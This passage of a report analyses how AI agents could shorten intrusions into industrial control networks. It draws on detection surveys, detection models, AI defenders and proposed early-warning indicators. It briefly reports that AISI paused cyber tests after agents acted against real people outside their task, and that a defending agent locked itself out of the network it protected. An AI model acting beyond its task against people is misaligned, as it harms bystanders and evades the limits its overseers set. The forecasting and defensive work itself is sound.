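A faster intrusion would probably be harder to catch, but the difference may be small if the intrusion still lasts weeks. Speed helps attackers most when the whole intrusion takes less time than staff need to recognise it and respond. Many plants collect so little data that they would miss even a slow intruder until something went wrong in the industrial process.

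### What defenders can see

Dragos, which sells OT network monitoring, estimates in its *OT Threat Landscape 2026* that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. It found adequate monitoring at 46% of the sites it assessed. Both figures could be right, because organisations that pay for an assessment probably take security more seriously than most.

In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began because someone noticed an operational problem, not because of an alert. Often nobody had collected the data that could have shown whether an intruder was involved. Help Net Security reports that when attackers entered a US utility in May 2025, neighbouring networks had so little monitoring data that responders could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards OT.

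Surveys give a similar picture. In *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, Muncaster (2026) reports that 13% of nearly 700 professionals claimed full visibility across IT and OT. The share was also 13% in the previous year's SANS report, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). Only 49% of respondents to that earlier survey had detection tools specific to OT, and only 26% of those called the tools highly effective, so about one respondent in eight had OT detection tools they rated that well.

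Respondents may also overrate themselves. In a Honeywell survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders, 88% called their OT security programme mature, but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment (described in gHale, 2026, *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*).

### How long detection takes

SANS surveys industrial security staff every year on how quickly they detected incidents. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* covers the 2024 survey, and Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, covers the survey published in November 2026. Siemens Energy's *Overexposed and underprepared*, a 2025 survey with the Ponemon Institute, found much longer detection times.

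| Survey | Respondents | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| SANS, 2024 | More than 530 | About 60% within 24 hours |
| SANS, 2025 | 330 | 49% within 24 hours, 17% after more than a month |
| SANS, 2026 | 696 | 41% within 24 hours |
| Siemens Energy, 2025 | 1,702 | 62% after more than a month, 28% after more than three months |

Zorz calls the 2026 result the first slowdown since SANS began tracking detection, but it may be partly chance. The 2025 figure rests on about 73 organisations, because only 22% of that year's respondents had an incident, and the 2026 figure rests on about 237. With samples this small, a fall from 49% to 41% is within the normal margin of error. Zorz puts the 2025 figure at more than half, which is correct if one leaves out the 13% who did not know their detection time. The fall is then larger and harder to attribute to chance.

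The gap between SANS and Siemens Energy is much wider. The two surveys apparently counted different events, since 77% of Siemens Energy's respondents reported a compromise in the past year that caused a loss of confidential information or disrupted OT. Ransomware, which is obvious to victims once it strikes, also made up 38% of the 2025 SANS incidents. Siemens Energy's survey has weaknesses too. Only 5.1% of the 33,290 people in its sampling frame gave usable answers, participants were paid, and the report warns that those who did not answer may differ from those who did.

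All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody found. Respondents to Siemens Energy's survey guessed, on average, that 41% of attacks on OT go undetected. If they were right, defenders would find about 22% of all attacks within a month.

### What "easy to notice" means

The CyOTE case studies are more hopeful, because they list about 430 traces per incident before the impact. Help Net Security reports that analysts classified 205 of these as "highly perceivable", or easy to notice, which seems to give defenders many chances to spot an intruder.

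The analysts made this judgement in hindsight, from public accounts rather than the victims' logs. Idaho National Laboratory defines perceivability by the number of traces a technique leaves and the potential for staff to detect them. In its study of the Kansas water plant, it rates 48 of the 56 traces before the shutdown as easy to notice, mostly because the systems would probably have logged the connections. But it also says that staff were unlikely to flag the logins as malicious, because several authorised people shared the account, so a trace can be rated easy to notice merely because a record of it would exist.

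Recognising an attack also depends on how often the same trace appears on an ordinary day. For the CyOTE programme, Bowman and Maccarone (2022), in *Development of a Bayesian Network to Model Malicious Cyber-Activity*, asked experts to estimate this and how likely each attack technique was to leave the trace. Their example of a strong trace has a 95% chance of appearing when an attacker uses the technique and a 0.2% chance otherwise, a ratio of 475. Their weak trace has chances of 20% and 14%, a ratio of only 1.4. About 17 independent weak traces would be as informative as one strong trace, and the 205 may include many weak ones.

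### Two models of detection

One way to estimate the effect of speed is to assume that detection depends only on elapsed time. Each day brings the same small chance that someone finds the intruder, through a routine check, a lucky observation or a warning from outside. If detection takes 60 days on average, an illustrative figure, the chance of catching the intruder before impact is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−length of intrusion in days ÷ 60)

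The opposite assumption is that detection depends only on how many traces the intruder leaves. Suppose staff have a 1.5% chance of noticing and following up each of the 205 easy traces, independently of the others. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.985^205, or about 95%. This formula does not include the length of the intrusion, so speed alone does not change the chance of detection.

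Neither model includes the time staff need to respond. The last column of the table adds this to the trace model by assuming that traces are spread evenly over the intrusion and that staff need a week to respond, so traces from the final week come too late.

| Length of intrusion | Elapsed time only | Traces only | Traces, with a week to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 days (CyOTE average) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
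| 72 days (the illustrative intrusion with AI) | 70% | 95% | 94% |
| 9 days | 14% | 95% | 50% |

In the elapsed-time model, even a moderate cut in the intrusion's length, from 185 days to 72, would raise the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 5% to 30%, so the same number of attempts would produce more than six times as many successes. In the model with a one-week response, the same cut makes almost no difference. The defenders' chances fall sharply only when the intrusion is not much longer than the response.

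### Which model fits the evidence?

Siemens Energy's figures fit the elapsed-time model well. If detection takes 60 days on average, the model predicts that 61% of intrusions would still be undetected after a month and 22% after three months, close to the survey's 62% and 28%. The SANS figures do not fit any constant daily chance of detection. Among the 2025 incidents with a known detection time, defenders found 56% within a day, 81% within a month and 90% within three months. This pattern of many fast detections and some slow ones suggests a mixture of noisy and stealthy attacks.

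Volt Typhoon's five-year footholds are strong evidence that elapsed time is not the main cause of detection. If intruders faced the same chance of detection every day and were caught after 60 days on average, fewer than one in a trillion would last five years. The group was mostly inactive during that time, so it presumably left few traces.

The number of traces can't be the whole explanation either. The Kansas intruder left dozens but finished within minutes. In Ukraine in 2015, according to Maschmeyer, the companies discovered the intrusion months before the blackout but did not act. Traces help defenders only if someone recognises them and responds in time, so the model that includes a response time fits the cases best.

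That model assumes that an AI agent leaves as many traces as a person. An agent might leave more, because agents often work by trial and error and every failed attempt can leave a record. If an intruder left 20 easy traces instead of 205, the chance of detection in the trace model would fall from 95% to about 26%, at any speed. The tests of AI agents don't compare how many traces agents and people leave on the same task.

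A fast intruder may even be easier to notice than a slow one who leaves the same traces. Bowman and Maccarone's weak trace appears about once a week in normal operation, or about 26 times in 185 days but only once or twice in nine days. Ten extra appearances would be hard to spot over the longer period but obvious over the shorter one. This helps only defenders who monitor the network, and few do.

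Better monitoring could therefore offset much of the attackers' gain. If agents cut a typical ransomware intrusion to between one and three weeks, a defender who took five days, the figure Dragos reports for well-monitored organisations, could often still stop it, while one who took the industry average of 42 days could not. But well-monitored organisations probably also have better staff and procedures, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

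### Do intruders still have to cross a watched boundary?

Unit 42 argues that defenders have time to catch intruders because intruders rarely go straight from first access to impact. They have to pass through several layers of control, leaving signals such as unusual logins at each one. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks told Help Net Security that this holds "even with AI assistance", because the intruder must still cross from IT to OT. If defenders detect and block that crossing, the speed of the earlier steps matters little.

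The SANS Institute's summary of Dragos' work adds some support, reporting that the same intrusions were slower and easier to notice and manage in well-designed networks, while attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in poorly divided ones.

Many plants, though, have no strong boundary. Dragos found poor separation between IT and OT in 81% of its assessments. Forescout found that OT devices often share network segments with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). Even where a boundary exists, an intrusion may not set off an alarm. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a network to find its weaknesses, the testers abused legitimate software already on the network without triggering an alert.

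Companies that do monitor often watch only the boundary. Dragos' *The Vital Role of xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) warns that they miss whatever happens deeper in the plant. An intruder who gets past the boundary unnoticed could work for months without further risk of an alert. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls for the boundary and Dragos sells monitoring for the plant behind it, so each company's advice matches its products. The argument about the boundary holds for plants that have one and watch it, but these are probably a minority.

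### Why plants respond slowly

A plant has to keep running safely, so its staff can't simply disconnect a suspicious computer as office technicians would. Doing that could stop production or leave operators unable to monitor the process. Responders first have to work out how a countermeasure will affect the process.

Fixing the underlying weakness takes even longer. Dragos judged that 71% of the flaws it reviewed in 2025 could wait for the next maintenance cycle or for other safeguards. Of the published advisories, 25% offered no patch or mitigation. In several cases, Dragos reported flaws that attackers were already using and waited more than 90 days for the manufacturer to disclose them.

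Cutting the plant off from the office network would often be the quickest response, but many staff don't know whether their plant could cope. Zorz reports that all the security chiefs who answered the 2026 SANS survey expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the IT network, and 62% were counting on manual controls as a temporary measure. SANS cautions that the sample of chiefs was small. Only 15% of practitioners said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. A plant manager who is unsure has good reason to ask for more evidence before ordering the disconnection.

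Waiting for more evidence can be rational. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker is using a particular technique in the plant on a given day. One of Bowman and Maccarone's strong traces raises that chance to about 32%, and few managers would stop a turbine on those odds. A second, independent strong trace raises it to more than 99%. Staff may have time to wait for the second trace if the intruder is slow, but a fast intruder may disrupt the plant before it appears.

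Staff also have to decide whether an odd event warrants a cyber investigation. Dragos found that 82% of organisations lack clear criteria for this. The refinery at Petro Rabigh lost its best chance to remove the intruders when engineers mistook the first shutdown for a mechanical fault. Few plants have people to spare for such questions. In Siemens Energy's survey, 62% of organisations had fewer than ten employees working on OT security. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

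Once staff recognise an attack, they often act quickly. In the 2025 SANS survey, they contained 65% of incidents within 24 hours of detection, while 15% took more than a week. Most of the avoidable delay therefore seems to come before anyone is sure an attack is under way. Recovery takes much longer, seven months on average in Siemens Energy's survey, but it begins after the intruder has been caught or has done the damage.

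### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use AI to reach a decision sooner after an intruder leaves a trace. According to Muncaster, a third of the organisations in the 2026 SANS survey were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats and anomalies in real time. But Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), which announces a survey that the company co-sponsored, suggests that few of these projects are well advanced.

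Dragos says its AI assistant cuts the work of sorting alerts and summarising incidents from hours to minutes. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and these tasks are only part of a response. Shorter responses would help much more against fast intrusions than slow ones. In the trace model, cutting the response from a week to two days raises the chance of stopping a nine-day intrusion from 50% to 91%. For a 72-day intrusion, the same cut adds only about one percentage point.

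Idaho National Laboratory's *Attack Chain Estimator (ACE)*, which is still a proof of concept, identifies attacker techniques in the text of threat reports and estimates which technique is likely to come next, based on the 27 CyOTE cases. Because it uses the order of the steps and not their timing, a faster attack in the usual order would not make its estimates less accurate. But people ran all 27 of those attacks, and AI agents may order the steps differently.

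Most plants will need years to catch up. The roadmap by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and the laboratory starts with basic data collection and reaches automation and AI analytics after 18 to 36 months. A plant that started in December 2026 would reach that stage between June 2028 and December 2029.

Fully automatic responses could remove the human delay but carry the same danger as hasty human ones. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one defending AI agent locked itself out of the network it was protecting. In a plant, a similar mistake could cause the shutdown the attacker wanted. Unit 42 recommends a narrower form of automation, in which engineers approve responses in advance and the system applies them only at the boundary between IT and OT. That could stop an intruder within minutes at plants that can run without the office network.

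## What would give early warning that timelines are shrinking?

Tests of AI agents would probably give the earliest warning that intrusions are getting shorter. Records of real intrusions would be more convincing, but there are very few of them, and they appear months or years late. No published figure is both early and convincing. One of the few figures that analysts update regularly is the lag between the best closed and open-weight AI models on cyber tasks, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put at six to seven months in October 2026. This lag shows how quickly capable tools spread, but not whether anyone uses them against a plant.

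### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator has a baseline, is published regularly, changes before attackers cause harm, and is unlikely to change for any reason other than faster attackers. Time to impact can't give early warning because it can only be measured after an attack succeeds. Mandiant's yearly median time to detection has a baseline, but it can also shift when the mix of cases changes.

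Sandworm apparently got faster without AI agents, so shorter intrusions don't by themselves show that agents are responsible. Defenders have to cope with shorter intrusions whatever the cause, but forecasters need to know the cause to judge whether the trend will continue.

Indicators that are early and repeatable tend to be less realistic. Testers can evaluate an AI agent before any harm occurs and repeat the test under the same conditions, but the test leaves out much of what slows attackers down in a real plant. A real incident includes those obstacles, but investigators can only work out its timeline afterwards, and every case is different.

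### Eight candidates

The table covers three kinds of indicators. Capability indicators measure what AI agents can do, diffusion indicators measure how widely attackers can get those abilities, and incident indicators measure what attackers have done.

| Indicator | Present baseline | Publisher | Delay | Value that should change the forecast | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: success on a control-system range with active defenders | 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, without defenders | No regular series; AISI planned in May to add defences | Weeks | Half of attempts succeed against a defender that stays the same between tests | A defender weaker than a plant's own staff |
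| Capability: agent's time to learn a realistic plant, compared with an engineer's | None | Nobody | Weeks | Ten times as fast | A simulated plant that is too simple |
| Diffusion: lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI and AISI | Weeks to months | Under 3 months on two measures, one of them private | Developers tuning models to public benchmarks |
| Diffusion: developers' misuse reports | Espionage against about 30 organisations in 2025 | Anthropic and other developers, irregularly | Months | A user without OT background reaches a plant's controls with a model's help | Better detection, or more publicity |
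| Incident: time from IT access to first attempt on OT | About 6 days at Petro Rabigh, 10 to 39 days in Ukraine in October 2022 | Nobody regularly | A month to over a year | Median under 2 days in at least 20 cases | Access bought from a broker |
| Incident: share of OT attempts by intruders without OT background | One clear case, Monterrey | Nobody | A month to over a year | Impossible to set before a first year's figure exists | Crude tampering with exposed devices |
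| Incident: time to detect and contain ransomware in OT | 42 days on average in 2025 | Dragos, yearly | 2 to 14 months | Under 3 weeks by the end of 2027 | Victims detecting it sooner |
| Incident: median time to impact | About two months | Idaho National Laboratory, no longer updated | Often over a year | Halved, with about 50 cases in each period | More ransomware in the mix |

Only three of the eight indicators are published regularly or occasionally: the open-weight lag, developers' misuse reports and Dragos' ransomware figure. The laboratory's median can't show anything new because the case studies have stopped. The other four are proposals, although testers and investigators already have some of the data needed for them. Each value in the fifth column is a judgement about what result would make a faster fall in time to impact more likely than it looks now.

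### Warnings from tests

Test results can change suddenly. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the office network that a model first took over in full in April. Its builders did not deliberately include an attack route, so the models had to find their own. Their safeguards were switched off for the test.

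This is a strong warning about the stages that take place in ordinary networks, but a range can give such a warning only once. After models solve it every time, it can't measure further progress, and testers have to build a harder range whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

Official statements can't replace a series of scores. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a December blog post by the agency's Peter Haigh, is strongly worded, but readers can't measure how much has changed between successive warnings by comparing their wording.

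*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on industrial equipment in an isolated OT laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, the most striking time so far.

Even if attackers crossed into real plants that fast, the forecast for sabotage would hardly change. In the illustrative intrusion, which AI shortened from 185 days to 72, crossing into OT took only about eight days, so removing that step would still leave 64. Learning the plant's process faster would matter more. If agents did that ten times as fast as people, instead of three times as in the example, the intrusion would take about 58 days. That is 3.2 times as fast as the original 185 days, well above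 the 2.5 times at the top of the forecast range for planned physical damage.

No published test compares how long agents and engineers take to learn the same realistic plant. Forecasters would probably learn more from such a comparison than from another test on an office network. Testers could report only the two times and the success rates, which would be enough for a forecast but of little use to an attacker.

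Active defenders would make ranges more realistic but scores harder to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in AI defenders that improve along with attackers, because the test stays difficult. This is a drawback for early warning, because if both sides always use the latest model, the attacker's score could stay level for years while attackers became much more dangerous to plants without AI defenders. A series of tests meant to give warning needs a defender that never changes, perhaps alongside one that improves.

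A series of test results can also be interrupted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents acted against real people outside their task, an incident it reported in August. By 1 October it could resume most of the tests, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring. The agents had been given internet access because real attackers have it, so a lower score under the new rules could reflect fewer tools rather than slower progress.

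### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI's October estimate is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that leads the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, using older open-weight models, and six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap has widened again. The lag also grows whenever a closed model jumps ahead, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in April. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

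Cyber tasks need their own figure because Epoch AI's May estimate for general ability was only four months. A forecaster who used it for cyber tasks would expect capable open tools two or three months too early.

Measurements of how far open models lag have errors in both directions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for cyber tasks, the true lag could be close to a year. Other errors make the gap look larger. Outside hosting companies may give testers a degraded version of an open-weight model, and AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models. A short lag on one public benchmark is therefore weak evidence, but it would be much stronger if a private test gave the same result.

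The lag is most useful for deciding when to check open-weight models. AISI published the first completion of Cooling Tower in May 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model should complete it in about November or December 2026 and match the Zero Energy result by about June or July 2027. If one did so well before those dates, that would show that the lag is shorter for long attacks than for benchmarks. There is already a hint of this: Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after a closed model first did, though only once in ten attempts.

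Open-weight models can already do some of an attacker's preparation cheaply. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. This work takes place before first access, so it is no reason to change a forecast of the time from first access to impact. In general, the spread of capable models affects how many attackers could work faster, but it is little evidence of how much faster any one of them would be.

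### What AI developers could publish

AI developers record when a user gives each instruction, which investigators at a victim almost never learn. A developer could therefore separate the hours an attacker worked from the weeks in which nothing happened. That would help reduce the largest uncertainty in the sabotage forecast, the share of time spent waiting.

AI developers' published reports of misuse do not yet give early warning that timelines are shrinking. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude's share of the work but not the time it saved. Anthropic detected that campaign in September and described it in November, a shorter delay than in most accounts of attacks on OT. But developers choose which cases to describe and when, and they don't use a common format. If the number of reports doubled, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness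 to publish.

A more useful report would give the dates of the user's first and last activity in each campaign, the stages the user attempted, the time spent on each, and whether the user seemed to know anything about OT. None of these details would identify the victim. Even one well-documented case could matter if it showed that a model had enabled a beginner to cross the boundary and reach a plant's controls.

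Misuse reports will cover a smaller share of misuse as open-weight models improve, because developers can't monitor how people use those models. A drop in reported misuse soon after the release of a strong open-weight model could mean that attackers had switched to it, so the two diffusion indicators need to be read together.

### How many incidents would it take?

An analyst comparing attacks from two periods needs more of them to tell whether the median time to impact has halved when durations vary widely. Of the 11 attacks for which this report tabulated the laboratory's totals, the Kansas attack was over in minutes, and the other ten took between nine and 575 days.

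Durations this uneven are easier to compare as logarithms, because a halving is then the same distance wherever it starts. The standard deviation of the ten natural logarithms, s, is about 1.23. If durations follow a bell curve on this scale, about two thirds of attacks take between 3.4 times less and 3.4 times more than the median. The usual formula for comparing two groups then gives:

attacks needed in each period = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 50

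The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the analyst an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. The analyst would need about 50 well-dated attacks a year to compare one year with the next, or about 17 a year to compare one three-year period with another. The laboratory's 27 cases are spread over 18 years, or 1.5 a year, and at that rate it would take 33 years to collect 50.

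Much of the spread comes from mixing ransomware with sabotage. Within either type, s is only about 0.96, so fewer cases are needed to detect a change. The number needed depends even more on the size of the change.

| Change in time to impact | Attacks needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Halved, all types mixed | About 50 |
| Halved, one type only | About 30 |
| Cut to a quarter, one type only | About 8 |
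| Cut by a third, one type only | About 88 |

The forecast range for ransomware includes a cut in intrusion time to a quarter, and a company that investigates many ransomware cases could confirm or refute that forecast within a year. The range for planned physical damage includes a cut by a third (a compression of 1.5). Perhaps a few such attacks happen worldwide each year, so no plausible number of incidents would be enough to detect a change of that size before the end of 2028. Forecasts for sabotage will have to rely on tests and on what happened at each stage of the intrusions.

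Small samples also produce false alarms. With five attacks a year and no real change, the typical duration would appear to at least halve in nearly one comparison out of five. The analyst's test would detect a real halving only about 14% of the time. Collecting more cases later can't fully make up for a small baseline. With a baseline of only 18 attacks, the analyst would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a halving, even with unlimited new cases.

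All of this assumes accurate dates, but the possible lengths of the intrusion behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout differ by a factor of about two, as much as the change an analyst is looking for. Successful attacks could also become quicker on average without any attacker speeding up, if defenders get better at stopping slow attackers.

The interval from IT access to the first attempt on OT avoids some of these problems. It can be measured even when defenders stopped the attack, as in Monterrey, and it ends before most of the deliberate waiting begins. But investigators draw the line between IT and OT in different places, so the figures would have to come from one publisher with a fixed definition.

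The share of attempts made by intruders without an OT background would show whether AI is bringing newcomers to industrial targets, which the median can miss. But investigators rarely have as much material as they did in Monterrey, so they would usually have to guess at the intruder's background, and a beginner with AI-written tools might look like an expert.

### US reporting rules

A US rule that would greatly increase the number of incident reports is nearly finished but not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline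 for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The proposed rule would have covered an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. If about one in 6,000 of them reported a well-dated attack on OT each year, analysts would have the 50 cases they need. But many commenters asked for a narrower scope. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, says the final text is not public and it is unclear how much CISA has changed.

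Reports made within 72 hours will be more useful for counting incidents than for measuring how quickly intruders move, because investigators usually need longer to find out when an intruder first got in. CERT Polska took more than three months to investigate an intrusion at one Polish plant. To measure speed, CISA would have to use later updates to collect the dates of first access, first contact with OT and first disruption, and publish the median times between them. No announced plan includes this proposal.

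Since 9 November, CISA has used its voluntary reporting form to ask in more detail what kind of incident occurred, and has described the attacker's activity using terms from MITRE's catalogue. CISA expects this to help it recognise when separate incidents are part of one campaign.

Federal reporting rules and the law on sharing cybersecurity information also affect how much operators share. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Combining those agencies' figures would mean reconciling the definitions first. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew the information-sharing law for another ten years.

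### European rules and statistics

The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Coverage is uneven because few member states met the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court when the four countries were more than 20 months late.

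ENISA publishes the resulting data only in anonymised and aggregated form, and the totals can mislead. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of Austria's national incident-response team criticises graphs that combine reports made under different laws. In 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures as the leading cause of reported incidents. Lendl suspects that the new directive contributed, since voluntary reports in Austria contain a much higher share of malicious incidents than mandatory ones. The published data can't show whether attacks increased or only reporting changed.

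Lendl proposes counting time from the month each country's law took effect, so that the jump caused by the law is visible. The same precaution would be necessary in the United States, where the number of reports will almost certainly rise sharply in the first year of mandatory reporting, whatever attackers do.

Large incident datasets contain few relevant cases. ENISA's 2025 threat report covers nearly 4,900 incidents in a year, but it does not focus on OT, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) counts only 11 operations across all sectors at its two highest levels of intensity in 2025, down from 18 in 2024, a fall small enough to be chance. According to EuRepoC, the attack on Poland's energy grid did not affect the intensity statistics because defenders stopped it before it could have a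 systemic effect. Counting only severe outcomes therefore misses attempts that could reveal a good deal about attackers' speed.

### Victims who don't publish

Many victims have reasons to keep an incident quiet, including their reputation, possible lawsuits and the risk of revealing their weaknesses to other attackers. Governments often promise confidentiality to persuade them to report. According to Mascellino, a US federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. Such protection probably brings in more reports, but it also keeps them out of the public record, so outside analysts cannot check the dates in them.

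Publishing yearly medians would be a reasonable compromise for ransomware, where one figure could cover dozens of victims. It would work less well for sabotage, because with two or three cases in a year, readers could often work out which victim a figure described. An agency would have to wait several years or combine its cases with those of other countries.

Extending the CyOTE case studies would be the quickest way to improve the public record. The set includes no attacks after 2023, and 10 of its 27 cases are ransomware. Idaho National Laboratory has released the dashboard and its data under an open licence, so other researchers could add newer attacks using the same method. Adding the attack on heating in Lviv and those on the two Polish power plants would bring the total to 30.
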